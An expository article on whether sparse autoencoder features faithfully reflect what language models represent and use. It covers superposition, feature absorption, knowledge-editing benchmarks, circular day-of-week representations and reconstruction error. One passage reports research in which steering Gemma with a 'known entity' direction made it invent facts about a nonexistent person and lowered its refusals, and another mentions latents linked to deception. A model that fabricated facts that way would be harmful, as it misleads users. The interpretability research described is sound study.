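# Do sparse features show what a language model knows, or only a convenient way to describe it?

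## What is a sparse feature basis, and what would make it faithful?

A sparse feature basis is a large set of directions learned from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers can use it to rewrite any momentary state of the network as a sum of a few of those directions. They usually learn the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. Since 2023, researchers have applied SAEs mostly to language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what such models do from their internal computations. Many of the directions are easy to name. For example, one is active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

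Researchers disagree about whether the model itself uses these directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an early SAE study from the AI company Anthropic, asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They were agnostic, though they thought that finding similar features in different models suggested the features had some existence beyond any one model.

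### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point, which is why researchers talk about directions.

Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream. Write h₀ for the token's starting vector, aₖ for the attention output of layer k and mₖ for its MLP output. The state after layer n, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is then

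hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

if one leaves aside some rescaling steps. Halfway up the model, a single vector holds the accumulated output of everything below it.

Reading such a vector number by number makes little sense in the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes one axis from another. An engineer could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically with different coordinates. Reading individual numbers makes more sense inside an MLP, where each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. This sets the axes apart from other directions in the space, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond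 to several apparently unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so that any single neuron takes part in many of them. (For now, a feature is a property or variable that the model represents internally, though there are several competing definitions.) Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in a small network. They trained it to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent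 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

The drawback of the pentagon is interference between features. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its neighbour gives about 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. A small negative bias followed by the ReLU removes this false signal. When several features are present at once, the false signals add up and this correction starts to fail, but rare features seldom coincide. Interference is much easier to limit in larger spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

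Elhage and colleagues could call the sparse structure the "ground truth" of this toy network because they had put the features in themselves. But they thought it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

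If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, it should be possible to separate it into them. This means working out thousands or millions of unknown strengths from a much shorter list of numbers, which is generally impossible but becomes possible when nearly all the strengths are zero. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as compressed sensing. In a language model, the directions are unknown too. Learning both the directions and the strengths is called dictionary learning, and an SAE is a simple, fast approximation to it. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used SAEs for the same reason as the Anthropic group, to find the directions that polysemantic neurons obscure.

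An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each unit i of the dictionary:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a learned list of weights and cᵢ a learned offset, so a unit is active only when x points far enough along wᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active units, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector b:

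x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts all of these numbers over a very large sample of activations so as to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with total strength, and λ sets its weight. Penalizing the number of active units would be closer to what researchers want, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The SAE could also lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Most designs prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

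The L1 penalty increases with a unit's strength, so it makes SAEs underestimate how strongly units are present. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this with an encoder that keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained these "TopK" autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Because the encoder fixes the number of active units in advance, the penalty is no longer needed. For example, He and colleagues' *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, uses only reconstruction error as its loss. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation.

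Two numbers usually accompany a trained dictionary. L0 is the average number of units active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of x from its mean)

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion sampled activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million units on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. On this measure, 100% is perfect reconstruction and 0% is no better than using the average activation every time. In the largest dictionary, roughly two thirds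 of the units were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues use "features" both for the meaningful concepts that a model supposedly represents as directions and for the units of their SAE. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) defines a feature in an SAE as the activation that a single latent neuron computes. Under that definition every SAE finds features, so we can't ask whether it has found any. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) separates the two senses by calling the SAE's unit a latent, "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". A latent is one unit of a learned dictionary, with a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction, while a feature is a variable that the model is supposed to have, whether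 or not any tool has found it.

"Basis" is also a loose term. In linear algebra, a basis of a d-dimensional space has d directions, and every vector has exactly one set of coordinates in it. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions is overcomplete, so the same vector has many possible sets of coordinates. In an SAE, the encoder determines which set is used, and it is trained to produce sparse ones.

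### Two dictionaries for the same activations

A small example shows what this pressure can do. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and produces only three activations. It produces (1,0) on a quarter of tokens, (0,1) on another quarter, and (1,1) on the remaining half. One dictionary has two directions, (1,0) and (0,1). Another adds a third direction for "both", along (1,1).

| Activation | Share of tokens | Active latents, two directions | Active latents, three directions |
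|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average (L0) | | 1.5 | 1 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly, so both have an explained variance of 1. The larger one uses fewer active latents and has a lower L1 penalty. With directions of length 1, its average total strength is about 1.21, compared with 1.5 for the two-direction dictionary. An ordinary encoder can compute the sparser code, since the three strengths for an activation (x₁, x₂) are ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Training therefore favours the dictionary with a latent for "both".

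The example does not show that the model has a variable for the combination of the two properties. In one model, some later neurons might respond to the first coordinate and others to the second, with none responding to the combination. In another, a later neuron might be active only when both coordinates are on. The activations at this layer could be identical in the two models, and because the SAE is trained only on those activations, it would learn the same dictionary for both. The two properties also need not be meaningfully related. Each is present on three quarters of tokens, so if they were independent, they would occur together on nine sixteenths of tokens, slightly more than the half assumed here.

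The arithmetic above favors combined latents because its properties are active three quarters of the time, which is not sparse. If two unrelated properties each occurred on one token in a thousand, they would occur together on one in a million, and a latent for the pair would save almost nothing. The incentive to learn combinations is stronger when properties often occur together, as many do in language. Demian Till argued early on, in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), that the L1 penalty may lead an SAE to learn common combinations instead of the individual features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for "red triangle" where the underlying factors are "red" and "triangle".

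Experiments with known features partly bear this out, but they also show how hard it is to define a true feature. The online post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* used data built from two pairs of features, always with one member of each pair present, and stored the features in a two-dimensional toy model. The SAEs mostly learned combinations of features. Commenters objected that the activations contained no evidence of the axes the experimenters had in mind. In the first dataset, the two features present always had equal strength, so every point lay on a diagonal, and the diagonals were the natural directions of the data. The post's author agreed about that dataset. The objection seems right for an SAE, which is trained only on the activations. But in a real model, where nobody knows the underlying features, the same ambiguity would keep researchers from learning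 what the model computes.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) placed four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, as the word "short" occurs only with the feature "starts with S", the SAE added the general feature's direction to the specific feature's latent and left the general latent inactive whenever the specific feature occurred. This again uses one active latent instead of two, with no loss of accuracy.

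Too much sparsity causes some of the trouble. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that an SAE mixes correlated features together when its L0 is too low, and concluded that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. The two-dimensional example behaves the same way under a TopK rule. With k = 1, the three-direction dictionary still reconstructs perfectly, but the two-direction dictionary can no longer reconstruct (1,1). With k = 2, both reconstruct perfectly and have the same loss. A better choice of L0 therefore removes the incentive to merge features, but doesn't make training favor the correct dictionary.

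### Why sparsity might still find the right variables

The hope behind the method is reasonable. A large model can be in an astronomical number of states, and Bricken and colleagues saw no way to understand them except by splitting each state into parts that can be understood separately. With a good dictionary, a researcher could calculate what each part contributes to the next layer, detect a particular part as the model runs, change the model's behaviour predictably, and show that the model uses a given property of the text in a given answer. Sparsity looks like a natural guide to the parts because any one sentence leaves out most of the things a text could be about.

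Bricken and colleagues also chose the SAE partly because more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms might find structure that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly extract whatever the SAE can. They also trained the SAE without using the activation's downstream effects. The two-dictionary example exploits this gap, but the gap also allows those effects to serve as an independent check on the result. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs at scale on text alone and found latents that were active on the same concept in several languages and in images. Amplifying a latent often changed the model's output in the way its description would suggest. It is hard to see how directions chosen only for convenient description would generalise so well.

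Sparse features may not be faithful, because the loss rewards both reconstruction and sparsity, and only reconstruction is tied to the model. Rewarding sparsity relies on an unproven assumption about how models are organised. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether their latents faithfully capture the model's computations. Two years later, in November 2026, Barez and colleagues advised treating an SAE's output as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

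### Four claims about a latent

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several claims as one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes four. The first is recovery, the claim that the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers a structure that exists. The second is interpretability, the claim that the SAE's latents have descriptions that correctly predict when they are active or what they do. For example, a latent that seems to stand for positive sentiment might be active on enthusiastic reviews. The third is mechanistic faithfulness, the claim that an explanation in terms of the latents names computations that the original model uses. The fourth is usefulness, the claim that the latents help with some task.

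*Recovery* means that the latent's direction matches one along which the model's activations vary with sentiment. This leaves open whether any later layer uses that variation and whether anyone can describe it, since the model's own variable might be a blend of warmth, formality and genre for which English has no word. Good reconstruction is poor evidence of recovery. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and L0. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The best, a TopK design, recovered 43%.

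*Interpretability.* The label "positive film review" may perfectly predict when the latent is active, even on text not used to write the label. But the model could still have one variable for praise, another for films, and none for the combination, as in the two-dictionary example. Latents can also have good labels when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and obtained automated interpretability scores similar to those for trained models.

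*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the claim that when the unmodified model evaluates a review, it uses the variable that the latent tracks. This is not fully independent of recovery, because any variable the model uses must be there to find, but it can be true of one latent in a dictionary that misses most of the other variables. It can also be true of a mislabeled latent. For example, people who looked only at the reviews on which a latent is most active might label it "is pleased" when it tracks "will recommend". And it can be true of a latent that is no help in practice. Models often have redundant pathways, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, so deleting a latent that the model uses may leave its evaluation unchanged.

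A latent can be useful without showing how the model works. One that responds mainly to exclamation marks could sort reviews fairly well, regardless of how the model uses them. A latent can even give working control over the model's verdict and still misidentify how the model reaches it. Lamsiyah and colleagues, following an argument by Makelov and colleagues, construct such a case with three coordinates. In a sentiment version of it, the first coordinate registers positive reviews, but nothing downstream depends on it. The second could change the verdict but normally stays at zero. The third carries the sentiment signal that the model uses. The verdict is the sum of the second and third.

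A positive review gives the activation (2,0,1) and the verdict 1, while a neutral review gives (0,0,0) and the verdict 0. When the positive review's coordinates are copied into the neutral review one at a time, only the third changes the verdict, raising it to 1. A latent that points equally along the first two coordinates does not touch the third. Yet copying the positive review's component along that latent changes the neutral activation to (1,1,0) and also raises the verdict to 1. An experimenter who ran only this second test could wrongly conclude that the latent is the model's sentiment variable.

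## In what sense could a feature be a unit of what a model knows?

Whether a latent matches a feature of the model depends on how "feature" is defined, and researchers have used at least four definitions. Suppose a dictionary contains a latent that is active on the names of French cities, and a researcher labels it "located in France". Each definition implies a different way the latent could fail to match a feature of the model.

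In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe features as interpretable properties of the input, such as sentiment or truthfulness. On this definition, it is an error for the latent to be active on Geneva or inactive on Lyon, and anyone can check for such errors by reading the text. But the definition excludes variables that people have no concept for, and it includes properties that the model detects but does not use.

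A second definition treats features as directions in activation space. Bricken and colleagues reasoned that if these directions are interpretable, there is probably a basic set of meaningful directions from which the more complex ones are built, and they called the directions in that set features. Under this definition, a latent could be active on exactly the right tokens and still be wrong, because its direction blends two simpler ones, perhaps "France" and "city".

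A third definition makes a feature a variable in the computation. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues (2025) start from a causal model, a simple algorithm that the network might be following. They then look for a part of the activation that plays the same role as one of the algorithm's variables. They test a candidate with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input but replace that part with the value it takes on another input. For example, an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable for the carry, which is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If a candidate holds the carry, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

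On this definition, a latent is mistaken if the network's output differs from the algorithm's. But the mismatch may also come from the algorithm, which researchers chose. Every method that Mueller and colleagues used to look for the carry variable in Google's Gemma-2 performed at chance. They suggested that the model may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form their methods couldn't find.

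Elhage and colleagues offered a fourth definition: a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for. This allows for features that nobody can name, and it fits the idea that a small network with superposition approximately simulates a much larger and sparser one. But to show that a latent doesn't correspond to a feature in this sense, we would have to know what the larger network would do.

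Bricken and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that removing superposition leads to one feature per neuron. In their example, a single neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally likely features, each of which predicts a different next token. Only one feature is present at a time. If the neuron is on for one feature only, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. A network with four neurons could avoid this, but then "large enough" depends on how many features there are, which the definition was supposed to determine.

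### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs build in the second definition. Templeton and colleagues based their work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. For an activation x, it can be written as

x ≈ b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is present (zero if it is absent), and b is a constant. This has the same form as the SAE's reconstruction formula, but here the strengths and directions are supposed to belong to the model.

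The hypothesis concerns only how a value appears in the activation, not how earlier layers computed it. They could compute the strength of "located in France" in a very nonlinear way, such as by looking up thousands of place names. The hypothesis also does not require that few features are present at once, or that there are more features than dimensions. Templeton and colleagues treat the second of these, the superposition hypothesis, as a further assumption.

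It also doesn't single out a dictionary, because both dictionaries in the previous section's two-dimensional example satisfy the formula exactly. And an activation could contain a term zᵢvᵢ that no later layer uses.

### Stored, readable and used knowledge

"The model knows that Paris is the capital of France" can mean three things. It can mean that the fact is stored in the weights, so the model would produce it if asked a suitable question. In this sense, the model knows the fact even while it is processing a cake recipe and no activation relates to Paris. It can also mean that someone with the right decoder could recover "France" from the activation at the word "Paris". Or it can mean that the model is using the fact to produce its current answer.

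Researchers draw these distinctions differently. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ask how a model holds and processes facts in its activations as it runs, and distinguish this from work on where the model stores facts. Bricken and colleagues distinguish showing that a network has learned a property from showing that it uses the property on a specific example. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents related to deception, warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

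An SAE directly addresses only readable knowledge, because it learns from activations. To learn what the weights contain, a researcher would have to run the model on many inputs and see which latents become active. Learning what the model uses would require intervening. For readable knowledge, an active latent suggests that some information is present, but as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, an inactive one doesn't show that the information is absent, because a more specialised latent may be carrying it.

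Another difficulty is that SAE features suit properties better than relations, such as the one between France and its capital. An SAE turns an activation into a list of active latents, each with a strength. A list with "Paris", "Rome", "France", "Italy" and "capital" describes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France and Rome is the capital of Italy", but it would describe the sentence equally well with the two countries swapped, because it doesn't record which city goes with which country.

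Part of the problem goes away because each token has its own activation. "Located in France" can be active at "Paris" and "located in Italy" at "Rome", which turns a relation between two things into a property of one. Mueller and colleagues' causal model for facts about cities works this way. It has variables for the city's country, continent and language, a variable for which of these attributes the prompt is about, and a final step that retrieves that attribute.

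The list still lacks the general relation. It does not show that the same relation links Paris to France and Rome to Italy, or that the model could get from France back to Paris. A dictionary could have a separate latent for each such fact, but no single latent would show what the facts have in common. That common structure is in the weights, and a researcher could see it in the latents only as a pattern across many cities.

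### Latents for known and unknown entities

Whether a model knows anything about an entity is simpler, since it is a property of a single entity. Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that track this property. They had Gemma 2 models complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs taken from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models, to record which latents were active on the last token of each name.

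They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on known entities than on unknown ones, or the reverse. To find latents that worked across all four types of entity, they ranked each latent by its worst score among the types. They also excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best latents were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top "unknown" latent was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", and the top "known" latent was active on the correct versions of both names.

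The researchers next steered the chat version of the model by adding a latent's direction to its activations as it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined to answer some of these. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, while adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly fewer than before. In one case, the "known" direction led it to make up facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. These interventions were strong, with added vectors about twice as long as the activations, so blocking a direction is a more informative test than adding one. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply.

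The effect also has a plausible mechanism. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known entities, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even when the entity was known. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, not just that researchers can read it, although the effects on refusals were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

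It is less clear what the latents represent. The names a model can recall facts about are mostly ones that appear often in its training data, so the latents could be tracking familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting was imperfect, since a model can guess an attribute correctly or fail to recall one for an entity it knows.

A different latent, from an older Gemma chat model, shows the ambiguity more clearly. It partly separated the questions that the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong, scoring 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But in ordinary text, it is most active on statements like a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So it may represent the general idea of something being unknown, rather than the model's own uncertainty in particular.

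### Changing one fact about a city

RAVEL, a test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes closer to testing the content of a model's knowledge. It checks whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others. For example, a researcher runs the model on "Paris is a city in the country of" but replaces the part of the activation that supposedly encodes the country with its value for Tokyo. The model should now answer "Japan". If the prompt is about the continent instead, the model should still answer "Europe" after the same replacement.

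Chaudhary and Geiger applied the test to four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, using 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew. For each SAE, they trained a mask to choose which latents to replace, so each attribute could be spread over any number of latents as long as the two attributes shared none. They did the same with the individual dimensions of the residual stream, which they call neurons, although the architecture gives these dimensions no special role. As an upper reference point, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation of the activation space specifically to make the replacements work.

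A method's score was the average of how often the target attribute changed correctly and how often the other attribute stayed the same. In an early layer, DAS scored 94 when the target was the country and 96 when it was the continent. Neurons scored 71 and 72, and the best SAE, a TopK design from OpenAI, scored 73 both times. The other three SAEs scored between 43 and 59. In a later layer, the OpenAI SAE fell to 70, slightly below the neurons.

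A method can score near 70 without really separating country from continent. To change the country, the mask replaced 89% of the neurons, which is close to swapping one city for another entirely. The country then changed correctly 96% of the time, but the continent was right only 46% of the time, and some of those successes must come from pairs of cities on the same continent. The OpenAI SAE had nearly the same pattern, at 95% and 51%. For some of the other SAEs, poor reconstruction was part of the problem. Substituting one SAE's reconstruction, without changing any attribute, removed about half of the model's knowledge of these cities.

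These were early SAEs on a small model. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in a comparison of more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and added facts about Nobel Prize winners. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn dictionaries at several levels of generality at once, did best. A supervised method based on DAS scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later used the same procedure on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, which scored 0.706. Five repetitions with different random seeds varied so little that chance can't explain the gap between this SAE and the supervised method.

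Mueller and colleagues included neurons in a similar comparison on larger models. The table gives the percentage of correct outputs, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
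| Neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from examples of the attribute, while an SAE has to cover every topic. DAS could also succeed through a pathway that the model normally doesn't use, as in the three-coordinate example of the previous section. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is fairer, since the same kind of mask selects from both. Averaged over layers, the latents separated these attributes slightly less well than neurons did in all six columns.

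Sparsity may partly explain why changing one attribute can also change another. A latent for "France" may also represent "Europe", just as a latent for "short" can also represent "starts with S". Replacing the country would then also replace the continent. Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores were often best when more than 400 latents were active at a time, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. They suspected that greater sparsity forces several concepts into each latent.

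Supervised directions still lead. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) presents a new method that beats most others on RAVEL but trails DAS in all six comparisons. But directions may be too restrictive. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear transformations were substantially better at locating causal variables in a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. That result needs some caution, because a flexible enough transformation might construct a variable that the model doesn't have.

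### Features that need more than one direction

The days of the week are the best-known case of a concept that doesn't fit a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models arrange them in a circle. They then gave models 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the activations for the starting day again formed a circle when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most. The researchers argued that a circular representation like this is the fundamental unit of computation for some problems.

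A circle suits the task because adding days becomes a rotation. If Monday is day 0, day k sits at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

and moving forward two days means turning by two sevenths of a circle. Neither coordinate is enough by itself. The first is about 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so a model that had only this coordinate couldn't tell them apart. Having the circle doesn't guarantee that a model can use it, though. GPT-2 has one too, but Engels and colleagues report that its accuracy on these tasks is trivial. The day is readable in GPT-2, but the model doesn't do the arithmetic.

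The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to break up the circle. Latent strengths can't be negative, so an SAE could cover the two axes with four latents, one for each half-axis. On average, it would need about 1.9 of them to rebuild a day, with a total strength of about 1.27. If it instead had seven latents, one per day, it would need only one at a time, with a strength of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct all seven points perfectly, so the penalty favours the second. Its latents would have excellent labels ("Monday", "Tuesday" and so on), but someone reading the labels would see seven separate features, because the circle would show only in the angles between the latents' directions.

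Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise this case. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle. In their version of the formula, an activation is a sum of points, one from each manifold that is currently relevant:

x = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₛ, with each pᵢ on its own manifold Mᵢ

If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the general formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues work out what an SAE would do if networks satisfied the general formula, but they don't claim that networks do.

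They describe two clean ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small group of latents that is active everywhere on it and whose strengths give the position, as the half-axis latents nearly do for the circle. Or it can tile the manifold, with each latent active in one region, as in the seven-latent dictionary. In tests on artificial data with known manifolds, capture was best when about four latents were active at a time and got worse with fewer or more. On real models, they found that SAEs tend to mix the two approaches, covering some regions too finely and others with several redundant latents, a pattern they call dilution. The reconstruction can still be good, but then the SAE preserves the geometry without any individual latent showing it.

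Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether such shapes affect what a model does. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved activations step by step from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding answers changed smoothly. This would explain why steering with a single latent often works badly, since it can push an activation off the manifold instead of along it.

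The continuous circle is disputed. In ordinary text, activations for weekdays do fall between the seven points, but this could be because the model represents intermediate positions on the circle or because the surrounding text shifts all seven days together. To distinguish these explanations, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) takes 32,799 web passages that end in a weekday, substitutes all seven days into each, and subtracts the average of the seven activations, which removes any shift the days share. If the days are separate spokes, as the title suggests, seven latents would describe them fairly well after all.

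The answer depends largely on how one defines a feature. If a feature is a property of the input, "Wednesday" qualifies, and a latent for it can be exactly right. But if features are variables in the computation, the variable is the day of the week and "Wednesday" is one of its values, just as "France" is one value of a city's country. On that view, the unit of knowledge would usually be a group of latents, and an SAE's training doesn't indicate which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the groups by looking at which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. The method worked on their artificial data and found some manifolds in real models. They consider it the best option currently available, but unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

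## How much of the model's activity does a dictionary leave out?

Even if every latent in a dictionary matched a feature of the model, the dictionary could still miss many others. The most direct sign of this is the reconstruction error, the difference x − x̂ between an activation and its reconstruction. Researchers usually summarize its size with explained variance, which was at least 65% for the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The online post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports 85% for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with 100 latents active. Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* (2026) reports 86.4% for a dictionary of 50,000 latents on the small open model OpenLLaMA-3B.

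These percentages can make the error seem smaller than it is because they refer to squared lengths. If a dictionary explains 85% of the variance, the squared error is 15% of the activation's typical squared distance from the mean, so the error itself is about √0.15, or 39%, as long as that distance. If it explains 65%, the error is about 59% as long.

A dictionary can also miss rare concepts with almost no drop in explained variance. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million, and its contribution to the activation is as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean. A dictionary that omits the concept loses only about one millionth of its explained variance.

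### Loss recovered

Researchers can also measure how much the error worsens the model's text predictions. They replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see how much the model's loss increases. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token.

Because a rise of, say, 0.2 in the average loss is hard to interpret, many studies convert it into a percentage:

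loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, Lₛ is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12. If the reconstruction raises the loss to only 2.2, the dictionary has recovered 9.8 of the 10 points of added loss, or 98%.

That sounds nearly perfect only because the comparison is with a model whose residual stream has been set to zero, which removes everything the model has computed about the token so far. That model's loss of 12 is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, so almost any reconstruction would look good by comparison.

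In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding comparison, which is to estimate how much training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the damaged model's loss. Developers know roughly how loss falls as compute increases, so they can read this amount off the curve. The table does this for the example above, assuming each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2.

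| Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| 98% | 0.2 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 32% |
| 99.8% | 0.02 | 79% |

The second row is close to what happened with GPT-4. OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, the model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI acknowledged in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that the dictionary did not capture all of GPT-4's behaviour.

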